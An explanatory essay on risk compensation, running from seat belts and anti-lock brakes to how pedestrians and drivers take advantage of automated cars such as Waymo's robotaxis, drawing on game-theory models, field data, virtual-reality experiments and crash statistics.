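A driver's seat belt can't protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make drivers reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as belt use rises. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav tested this with American data from 1983 to 1997, when states were adopting belt laws at different times. They estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, and found no significant effect on deaths outside cars. Some earlier studies had found more deaths where belt use was higher. Cohen and Einav attribute this to people being more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, and the pattern disappeared once they allowed for that.

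Seat belts saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the official estimate was 5,536. Drivers taking more risks when belted could explain some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that people who obey belt laws tend to be more cautious, so they probably have fewer crashes in which a belt could save them.

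Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that laws letting the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. In one of their analyses, the reduction grew from about 5% in the first year to about 9% after four or more years. If drivers aimed for a constant level of risk, it should have faded. Most of their estimates show no change in deaths outside cars. When they gave more weight to populous states, though, these deaths rose in three of four versions of the analysis after states tightened an existing law, so drivers may have compensated somewhat by taking more risks.

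Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think that researchers still underrate the driver's response. They note that studies based on crashes and crash tests find that seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. They attribute the gap to crash studies ignoring changes in driving and differences between people who wear belts and people who don't. Part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. If a belt halves the wearer's chance of dying and half of all drivers wear one, then 1% more wearers would reduce deaths by only about 0.33%, even if nobody drove differently. Cohen and Einav's estimate is 0.13%, which leaves a smaller gap to explain.

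The best evidence for compensation comes from anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during hard braking. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers in Munich to cabs with or without these brakes and recorded their accidents from 1981 to 1983. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the cabs with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents, and their drivers drove more carelessly. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied drivers in Washington State over five years from 1992. Purdue University reports that the study found more dangerous driving was enough to cancel the modest benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes. The US road safety agency NHTSA, however, found no significant difference in speed, following distance or lane changes when it lent drivers cars fitted with recording instruments for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. But the taxi drivers had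 years to learn what the brakes allowed, and a month may be too short.

Studies of bicycle helmets provide little support for risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which 18 did not support the theory, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers cycled more safely than others. Careful people may be more likely to buy a helmet, though, so this doesn't show that helmets make people careful.

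Wilde's supporters also cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Serious accidents fell sharply, then returned to their earlier trend once drivers found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that people adjust to the danger they perceive. It doesn't show that they aim for a fixed level of risk, because the switch didn't make the roads permanently safer, and any theory in which frightened drivers take more care predicts the same result.

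Most of this evidence suggests that people usually compensate for only part of the gain. In 1984, Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* found some compensation in American data but concluded that the engineering gains were much larger. Peltzman has since called his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work". In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that critics accept the basic theory but disagree about the size of the response in particular cases. Compensation is most likely to cancel a small gain, such as that from early anti-lock brakes.

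### A car that always gives way

An automated car that brakes for people also protects those outside it, so a pedestrian can save time by crossing in front of it. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, analyses this using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a driver at a crossing play a milder version, in which each would rather go first but both do badly if neither gives way. The pedestrian usually waits, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

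Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, put numbers on a game like this. Suppose crossing at once is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting costs 1 and a crash costs 1,000. If the car yields with probability *p*, stepping out is better than waiting when

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000 > −1

which is true when *p* is above 999 ÷ 1,001, or about 99.8%. With a human driver who yields 99% of the time, stepping out is worth about −9, so the pedestrian waits. With a car that always yields it is worth 1, so the pedestrian goes.

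The 99.8% depends heavily on how bad a crash is assumed to be. If 1 stands for ten seconds of the pedestrian's time, then 1,000 stands for less than three hours, which is very little for a serious injury. Someone who valued their life at forty years of time would step out only if the car failed to yield in fewer than one in 63 million encounters. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, expects automated vehicles to crash occasionally even when their equipment works. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, also limits the argument to cases where the car has enough distance to see the pedestrian and stop. A sensible pedestrian would therefore step out in front of an automated car only if it has room to brake.

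TransportXtra, a transport news site, reports Millard-Ball's caveat that pedestrians must also be able to recognise automated cars, or there must be few human drivers left. The table shows why this matters, using the original costs and assuming that automated cars always yield, human drivers yield 99% of the time, and pedestrians can't tell them apart.

| Share of cars that are automated | Chance that the next car yields | Value of stepping out | Pedestrian's choice | People hit per 10,000 encounters |
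|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | −9.0 | wait | 0 |
| 50% | 99.5% | −4.0 | wait | 0 |
| 85% | 99.85% | −0.5 | step out | 15 |
| 95% | 99.95% | 0.5 | step out | 5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.0 | step out | 0 |

Stepping out becomes worthwhile when about 80% of cars are automated. Injuries then rise from zero, even though each crossing is safer than it would have been before. The rule that partial compensation leaves people safer doesn't apply here, because it compares the new number of risky acts with the old number, which was zero. Real pedestrians differ from one another, so the change would be more gradual than in the table, but a period when most cars are automated could still be more dangerous than the periods before and after it. If pedestrians could recognise automated cars, they would step out only in front of those, and in this example nobody would get hurt.

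### Making it costly to step out

A manufacturer could remove the incentive to step out by making the car yield only 99.7% of the time. If everybody knew this, stepping out would be worth −2, so pedestrians would wait and no one would be hit. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the car and the pedestrian can signal their intentions only by their positions. In that model, the best behaviour for both includes some chance of a collision. In practice, children and distracted people would still walk into the road, and the car would hit three in every thousand of them. A company would have a hard time defending a decision to program this deliberately.

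Milder penalties could also work. Şahin and colleagues describe a proposal for cars that come uncomfortably close to people without creating a serious risk of a crash. They also add fines and social disapproval to the simple game. If the car always yields, stepping out is worth 2 more than waiting, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2 to deter people. With a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed 200, a fifth of the assumed loss from a crash. Disapproval from people nearby costs nothing to enforce and might be enough when the pedestrian is in no hurry. In Şahin and colleagues' virtual-reality experiment, people jaywalked more in front of automated cars, largely because the risk was lower.

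If nothing deters pedestrians, the main drawback in Millard-Ball's account is delay. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's trip to a drive along a road full of small children with no adults around. Cities could respond by putting up fences and fining jaywalkers, or they could accept the change and give more streets to walking. Some travellers might go back to driving themselves, because pedestrians are less willing to step out in front of a human driver, and that would bring back some of the danger that automated cars had removed.

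### When a helmet counts against its wearer

A safety rule can also discourage people from protecting themselves. Suppose an automated car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to minimise injuries would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Riders who know this have a reason to ride without one. The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed this dilemma in *Wired*, and according to Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014), he argued that a program that prefers to hit one kind of object over another looks like a targeting algorithm. Participants in Robohub's poll preferred to leave the choice to chance.

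Nobody seems to have measured how such a rule would affect helmet use, but we can work out roughly how large the effect could be. Suppose a helmet cuts a rider's risk of death by a third, and that every car follows the rule. Let *s* be the share of a bareheaded rider's risk that would come from these dilemmas if cars chose at random. Under the rule, a rider with a helmet gets hit in all of them instead of half, and a rider without one is never hit. Taking the bareheaded rider's original risk as 1, the risks are

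with a helmet: ⅔ × (1 − *s*) + ⅔ × 2*s* = ⅔ + ⅔*s*

without a helmet: 1 − *s*

Wearing a helmet remains safer as long as *s* is below one fifth. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* reports almost 5,000 motorcyclist deaths in the United States in 2018, so these dilemmas would have to cause about a thousand deaths a year before riders were better off without helmets. The true number is probably tiny, since each dilemma requires an unavoidable crash with two riders within reach, only one of them wearing a helmet. If the dilemmas caused one death in 500, a helmet would cut a rider's risk by 33.0 percentage points instead of 33.3.

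The effect could be larger if riders overestimate how often the dilemma arises, as they might after a widely reported crash. A designer can avoid the problem by leaving helmets out of the rule or choosing at random, since a helmet then has no effect on who gets hit. Both options lead to somewhat worse injuries in the rare cases where the dilemma does arise.

Rules for ordinary driving could matter much more, because they apply on every trip. If cars left less room when overtaking riders with helmets, and this made those riders 50% more likely to be hit, the extra collisions would cancel the helmet's benefit.

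## How road users behave around automated vehicles

Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities, so researchers can check whether other people take advantage of them, as the crossing game predicts. The largest comparison is of drivers changing lanes.

### Cutting in front of an automated car

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared the room drivers left when they changed lanes in front of an automated car with the room they left in front of a human driver. It used 25,906 nine-second clips published by Waymo, Google's sister company, which runs driverless taxis. The clips track the Waymo car and everyone around it, and they contained 706 lane changes in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of a human driver nearby. The researchers measured the gap from bumper to bumper at the moment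 the car crossed into the lane.

| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car moving in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| How much faster it was than the car behind (median) | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The typical driver left the Waymo car two metres less space when changing lanes, but the gaps in the two groups overlap a lot. In a random pair of lane changes, one of each kind, the Waymo car would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

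Lane changes in front of the Waymo car also happened at higher speeds. To check whether speed explained the shorter gaps, Alhuraish and colleagues looked only at cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The median gap was then 7.51 m in 291 cases with the Waymo car and 9.25 m in 1,007 cases with human-driven cars, so most of the difference remained.

Gaps under 5 m were rarer in front of the Waymo car, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that drivers think they can do anything around it without consequences. This may be because Waymo cars keep further back from the car ahead, so drivers moving in seldom have to enter a very small gap.

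### Exploiting the car or judging it correctly

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the shorter gaps, and both could be true. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will not speed up to keep them out. Others may need less room to feel safe because they have noticed, perhaps unconsciously, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably.

Moving in 7.6 m ahead of an automated car may be no more dangerous than moving in 9.6 m ahead of a person who might be looking at a phone, provided drivers have judged the car correctly. But if they are relying on its reputation, they will be wrong whenever it fails to brake.

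Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger difference in speed as a sign of exploitation, because drivers seem to come in fast and expect the car to make room. But a car that has just moved in is already ahead, so if it is faster, the gap grows. At the median speeds in the table, the gap grows by about 1.9 m a second in front of the Waymo car and 1.1 m a second in front of a human driver, so a gap that starts two metres shorter in front of the Waymo car is as long as the other in a little over two seconds. Drivers who are pulling away need less room, whoever is behind them. The check on speed did not rule out this explanation, because it matched the speed of the car behind and not the difference in speed between the two cars.

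The recordings also leave other explanations open. People may move in because Waymo cars leave them space. The human drivers in the comparison were up to 75 m away from the Waymo car, possibly in denser traffic. The paper's figures for the smallest distance during the lane change (12.1 m and 13.2 m) are also larger than the gaps at the start of the lane change, so the two measures can't be directly comparable. The result is therefore only weak evidence about why people leave Waymo cars less room, though it is good evidence that they do.

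In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) compared Waymo cars with test cars from the ride-hailing company Lyft at junctions where every driver must stop and take turns. The Lyft cars drove more cautiously. When a human driver had crossed first, the Lyft car passed the same point 7.4 seconds later on average, compared with 5.3 seconds for a Waymo car and between 4 and 5 seconds for human drivers.

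Rahmani and colleagues also estimated, moment by moment, which of two cars would reach the crossing point first. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had often pushed in, meaning that they had been on course to arrive second. Those who went ahead of a Waymo car had pushed in no more often than Waymo cars did to them. This fits the idea that people take more advantage of a more deferential car. But the Lyft recordings all come from Palo Alto and the Waymo ones from six cities, so differences in drivers and junctions could also explain the difference. The consequences were mild, as the hardest braking a Lyft car needed averaged about 0.65 metres per second squared.

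### Jaywalking in virtual reality

Pedestrians risk more serious injury than drivers, so researchers usually test them in simulations. Şahin and colleagues gave 36 people, with an average age of 25, virtual-reality headsets and asked them to deliver pizza across a 12-metre street. Traffic came in two waves with a gap of about three seconds between them. A participant could step out into the gap or wait for the second wave to pass.

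The first car of the second wave was either automated or human-driven. The researchers had told participants that automated cars would always stop and that human drivers might not. Participants could use a hand gesture to ask a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. In some trials, participants could deliver in time to earn two points instead of one only if they jaywalked, and they believed that their pay depended on their score.

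Şahin and colleagues found that participants jaywalked about 26% of the time when they didn't know whether a human driver would stop, compared with 73% in front of an automated car. The difference disappeared when the automated cars were compared with human drivers who stopped when asked (71% against 72%). Participants apparently responded to the risk of being hit and otherwise treated automated cars no differently. The second comparison is less reliable than the first because it leaves out people who had already crossed without asking, so the trials it includes depend partly on what participants did.

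Other people in the scene also affected jaywalking. Participants jaywalked 38% of the time when alone and 74% when another pedestrian stepped out first, but that pedestrian had also stopped the traffic, so following was safe. A mother and child who waited at the kerb had no detectable effect. A police officer reduced jaywalking to 16%.

In one experiment, when time was short, participants earned two points for jaywalking in front of an automated car and one for waiting. When an officer was present, the officer caught jaywalkers half the time and anyone caught scored nothing, so jaywalking earned one point on average, the same as waiting. Points weren't the only influence on participants' choices. When there was plenty of time, waiting also earned two points, but they still jaywalked in about 35% of trials.

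Participants rated the simulation as not very realistic, and no one can be hurt in it. The researchers told participants how automated cars behave, to imitate people who have grown used to them. The experiment therefore tests what people do once they believe the car will always stop, which most people today may not believe.

### Studies that find more caution

He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, surveyed 417 pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Wuhan, a Chinese city with driverless taxis. About 90% had at least slight concerns about automated cars, and 80% would feel safer with a human driver in an emergency. Respondents also rated how likely they were to take risks around automated and human-driven cars, such as rushing over a crossing as a car approached fast, from 1 (unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

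Pedestrians and cyclists gave slightly lower scores for automated cars in two of three situations, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.45). Drivers were slightly less aggressive towards automated cars (*p* = 0.043). For example, the score for changing lanes where a road narrows was 3.46 with an automated car and 3.65 with a human driver.

The scores average only the answers from 3 to 5, which leaves out people who would never rush across. The survey therefore compares how willing the remaining people are, not how many people are willing. The reported statistics also suggest that the tests compared a few averages, one per situation, instead of hundreds of individual answers, which would make a real difference hard to detect. He and colleagues attribute the result about pedestrians to limited statistical power.

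Other studies disagree on whether people are more cautious around automated vehicles. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study of 180 people in which pedestrians waited longer before crossing when the traffic included automated cars. Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, cite research that found people more wary of a car with no driver, and a field study in which people mostly crossed as usual. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of automated truck convoys, summarises a survey of 493 Australians who were more willing to take a risky crossing in front of an automated car, which they considered less dangerous and trusted more.

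These results are consistent if people's behaviour depends on how likely they think the car is to stop. People who distrust the technology hang back, and those who have learned that it always yields step out. If so, the caution seen in studies of people new to automated vehicles may not last. In the study of 180 people, some teenagers noticed that the virtual cars reacted to them and began to play with the cars by moving back and forth in the road.

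There is less evidence from real streets. He et al. had observers ride in Wuhan's driverless taxis for two weeks and record 452 incidents of emergency braking or of the automation switching off. Their statistics imply that about a sixth of the incidents were stops for pedestrians or cyclists and about a third were reactions to vehicles rushing at the taxi. Of 32 test operators they asked, 19 gave heavy traffic as the main reason for taking control and two gave malicious overtaking. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) analyses how pedestrians change speed from moment to moment while crossing in front of real automated cars. To find out whether people step out more often in front of robotaxis than in front of human-driven cars, researchers would need to count crossings in front of both on the same streets.

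### Drivers who learn when to nudge the wheel

The people inside a car can adapt too. Many new cars can steer and keep their distance on their own but need a driver to watch the road and take over. The car reminds the driver to pay attention, often after it detects no hands on the wheel for a while. If the driver ignores the reminder, the warnings escalate, and the car may eventually slow down and lock the driver out of the automated system.

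The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, studied how drivers respond to this rule. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and had never used such a system before. According to IIHS totals that Wilson quotes in *Source*, the drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles.

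According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, many drivers quickly learned the timing of the attention reminders. Malay Mail (2024) reports that they responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel, which mostly stopped the warnings from escalating. The institute's president, David Harkey, said that such systems train drivers to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

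Nudging the steering wheel in response to a warning is gaming in the sense used for credit scores. The driver must pay attention, but the car monitors only the wheel, and a nudge takes almost no effort. However, about half of the warnings came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Some of those drivers may have been watching the road, and for them a nudge was a reasonable response to a false alarm.

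Drivers also paid less attention overall. In a separate month-long study, 29 volunteers were distracted 30% of the time while driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check a phone or eat than when they drove without it, and some became more distracted as the weeks went on. In an earlier study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, signs of disengagement became more than twice as common over a month of driving with Pilot Assist.

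Drivers may relax because they think the car has made the trip safer, which would be risk compensation. They may also be bored, since watching a machine drive is monotonous. Either way, they give less attention to a task the system still relies on them to do. The studies were small and measured attention, not crashes, so they don't show whether the lost attention outweighs whatever safety the automation adds.

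A designer can make the reminder harder to game by measuring something closer to attention, such as where the driver is looking. A lender applies the same remedy when it replaces a feature that loan applicants can easily fake with one that is harder to fake.

### Does any of this cancel the safety gain?

Researchers do have crash records for driverless taxis. In *Rise of the machines*, published by IIHS in July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers left out motorways, which the driverless cars did not use at the time.

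The comparison is difficult because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
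|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Ran into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Involved a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

These counts include crashes that other people caused, so if drivers cut in more closely or pedestrians stepped out more often, the resulting crashes are among the 64. The 68% reduction therefore includes the effect of any extra risk that people took around Waymo's cars in those years. Crashes would have had to be about three times as frequent to cancel the reduction, by the offset arithmetic of the last section.

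People's reactions may still have reduced the gain. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main cause in 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo's cars rarely ran into the car in front, but their advantage was much smaller in crashes where they were hit from behind, and the interval for that type just includes no advantage. Drivers who follow too closely, or who are surprised when the car brakes, would cause such crashes. Rahmani and colleagues found that human drivers needed to brake harder when following an automated car through a junction than when following a human driver, perhaps because they weren't sure what the automated car would do.

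Waymo's advantage also varied between cities. Its crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. The pedestrian and cyclist figures are based on one and three crashes, too few to show whether either group is safer.

Waymo's own comparison covers many more miles. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. In September, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 86% fewer involving cyclists, than human drivers would have had. The company also claimed 82% fewer injury crashes overall, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), while Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer.

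The studies' agreement is reassuring because their methods differ. Those that use Waymo's approach add an estimate of the crashes that people don't report, while Teoh and colleagues removed the Waymo incidents that people wouldn't have reported. Both approaches rely on Waymo's mileage figures, though, and in both, Waymo's results look better partly because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty.

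Sellers, in *Robotaxi hooligans*, reports that a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven vehicles. These were liability claims, which mainly reflect crashes where someone holds the Waymo car responsible. If another driver cuts in too closely and takes the blame, the crash may not appear in these figures. Counts of all crashes, regardless of fault, are therefore a better guide to whether other road users' reactions to the cars cancel out the safety gain.

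Those counts don't include crashes between two other road users, such as when a driver brakes for a jaywalker and is hit by the car behind. They also don't show what will happen if automated cars become common enough for people to rely on them everywhere. Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the population if they increase traffic.

Their results also apply only to Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough information about their mileage. The comparison is with human drivers in general, including drunk and distracted ones, so a car can do better than the average driver and still do worse than a careful one.

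### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

If people take advantage of a deferential car, the company can make it less deferential, as Waymo did in 2025. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025, *Wall Street Journal*) describes how the company's cars in San Francisco used to wait at stop signs and let everybody in. Residents then noticed them pulling away faster, changing lanes more boldly and passing closer to other cars. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo car started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past the front of it on a crossing.

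Chris Ludwick, a senior product manager at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. He did not say that people had been exploiting the cars, but the two problems overlap, since a car that everyone pushes in front of will hold up those behind it.

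As an example of the trade-offs, Ludwick said that a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't block the road either, so Waymo's cars now go around a stopped delivery truck as a person would. Some of the other reported behaviour is harder to defend. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket. Residents reported cars rolling through stop signs, though Waymo says it designs them to stop fully.

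These are anecdotes, and the article doesn't include any measurement of whether people became less likely to push in. The comparison with Lyft's cars gives some reason to expect that they would. But its Waymo recordings came from before this change, when Waymo's cars already got through junctions much as people do. Making them more assertive may therefore have helped less than moving from Lyft's driving style to Waymo's would have.

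It is also unclear whether the new style affected safety. The IIHS data end in 2024. Waymo's own figures for serious injury crashes have improved since the change, from 91% fewer than human drivers in Bindley's article to 94% fewer in June 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 95% fewer in September (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). Waymo's total mileage more than doubled over this period, so a large increase in serious crashes should have lowered the percentage. A small increase might not have, especially as the company was also expanding into new areas.

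In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the American transport safety board, describes how the child ran out between stopped vehicles and how the car, travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, braked. The board had not determined a cause and did not mention the car's driving style. The crash happened after the change in driving style, but that is not evidence that the change caused it.

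Sellers notes that a software update can change how a whole fleet drives overnight, and suggests that insurers ask for incident rates for each version of the software. Those rates would also help to show whether more assertive driving is less safe.

Assertive driving can deter people from taking advantage of automated cars only up to a point, because a car that takes its turn at a stop sign must still brake for a person in the road. A pedestrian who is sure of this can step out however assertively the car drives. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow some variation in how the cars behave, so that people can't exploit them systematically. Rahmani and colleagues, however, want automated cars to be easier to predict, because confusion makes the drivers behind them brake late. A designer could satisfy both by having the car signal clearly what it is about to do, without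 always yielding.

### Small penalties

A car could also make stepping in front of it unpleasant without making it dangerous. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this with a real automated car. In their model, the car and the pedestrian approach the same point, and each repeatedly chooses to go fast or slow. The best strategy for both is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to yield.

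Each of 27 pedestrians crossed in front of the car 20 times. For safety, the car moved at 0.2 metres per second, much slower than walking pace, and a person on board could stop it at any moment. The researchers had the pedestrians take small steps to slow them down too.

In Soni and Fox's experiment, pedestrians got their way in 57% of conflicts with the car. This share doesn't measure how bold people are, because the researchers started the car closer after each crossing the pedestrian won and further away after each one they lost, which pushes the share towards half. The value the pedestrians seemed to place on avoiding a clash is more useful. Their behaviour fitted the model best if a clash was as bad as losing three seconds, whereas a real collision should be as bad as losing millions. Soni and Fox think people were also avoiding the discomfort of having the car come too close.

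If pedestrians weigh the time they save by going first against the risk of a clash, small penalties can deter them, but only if the car applies them often. Suppose going first saves a pedestrian two seconds and a clash loses them three. Stepping out is no longer worthwhile if the car keeps going at least 40% of the time. If a clash were as bad as losing a million seconds, a chance of about one in 500,000 that the car keeps going would be enough. Frequent small scares may be easier to defend than rare serious injuries, but they would also affect children and people with poor sight.

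The three seconds may also just reflect a very slow car that could not hurt anyone. The person on board had to stop the car three times. Each time, the pedestrian admitted to testing the safety stop on purpose, and all three said they would have been less aggressive without it. Once they knew that the car would stop, they took advantage of this, as the crossing game predicts.

### Enforcement and unmarked cars

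Police can also impose the penalty. In Şahin and colleagues' experiment, an officer who caught only half of the jaywalkers cut jaywalking by more than half. Real streets rarely have an officer, so the chance of being caught is small. Automated cars could raise that chance because they record their surroundings. The transport safety board used video from the Waymo car to reconstruct the Santa Monica crash. A city that used such recordings to fine pedestrians would have to decide whether it wanted taxis to be used for surveillance.

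Another option is to stop people from recognising the car as automated. Şahin and colleagues mention companies that tested unmarked automated vehicles to avoid harassment, after incidents that ranged from rude gestures to someone pointing a gun. Some of that hostility came from people who felt unsafe around the cars, and hiding the cars doesn't address that cause.

Leaving automated cars unmarked would also deter people from stepping out in front of them, but in the crossing game this works only until most cars are automated. Disguising the cars may be impractical, because Waymo's and Lyft's cars have sensors on the roof and bodywork that make them easy to recognise without a logo.
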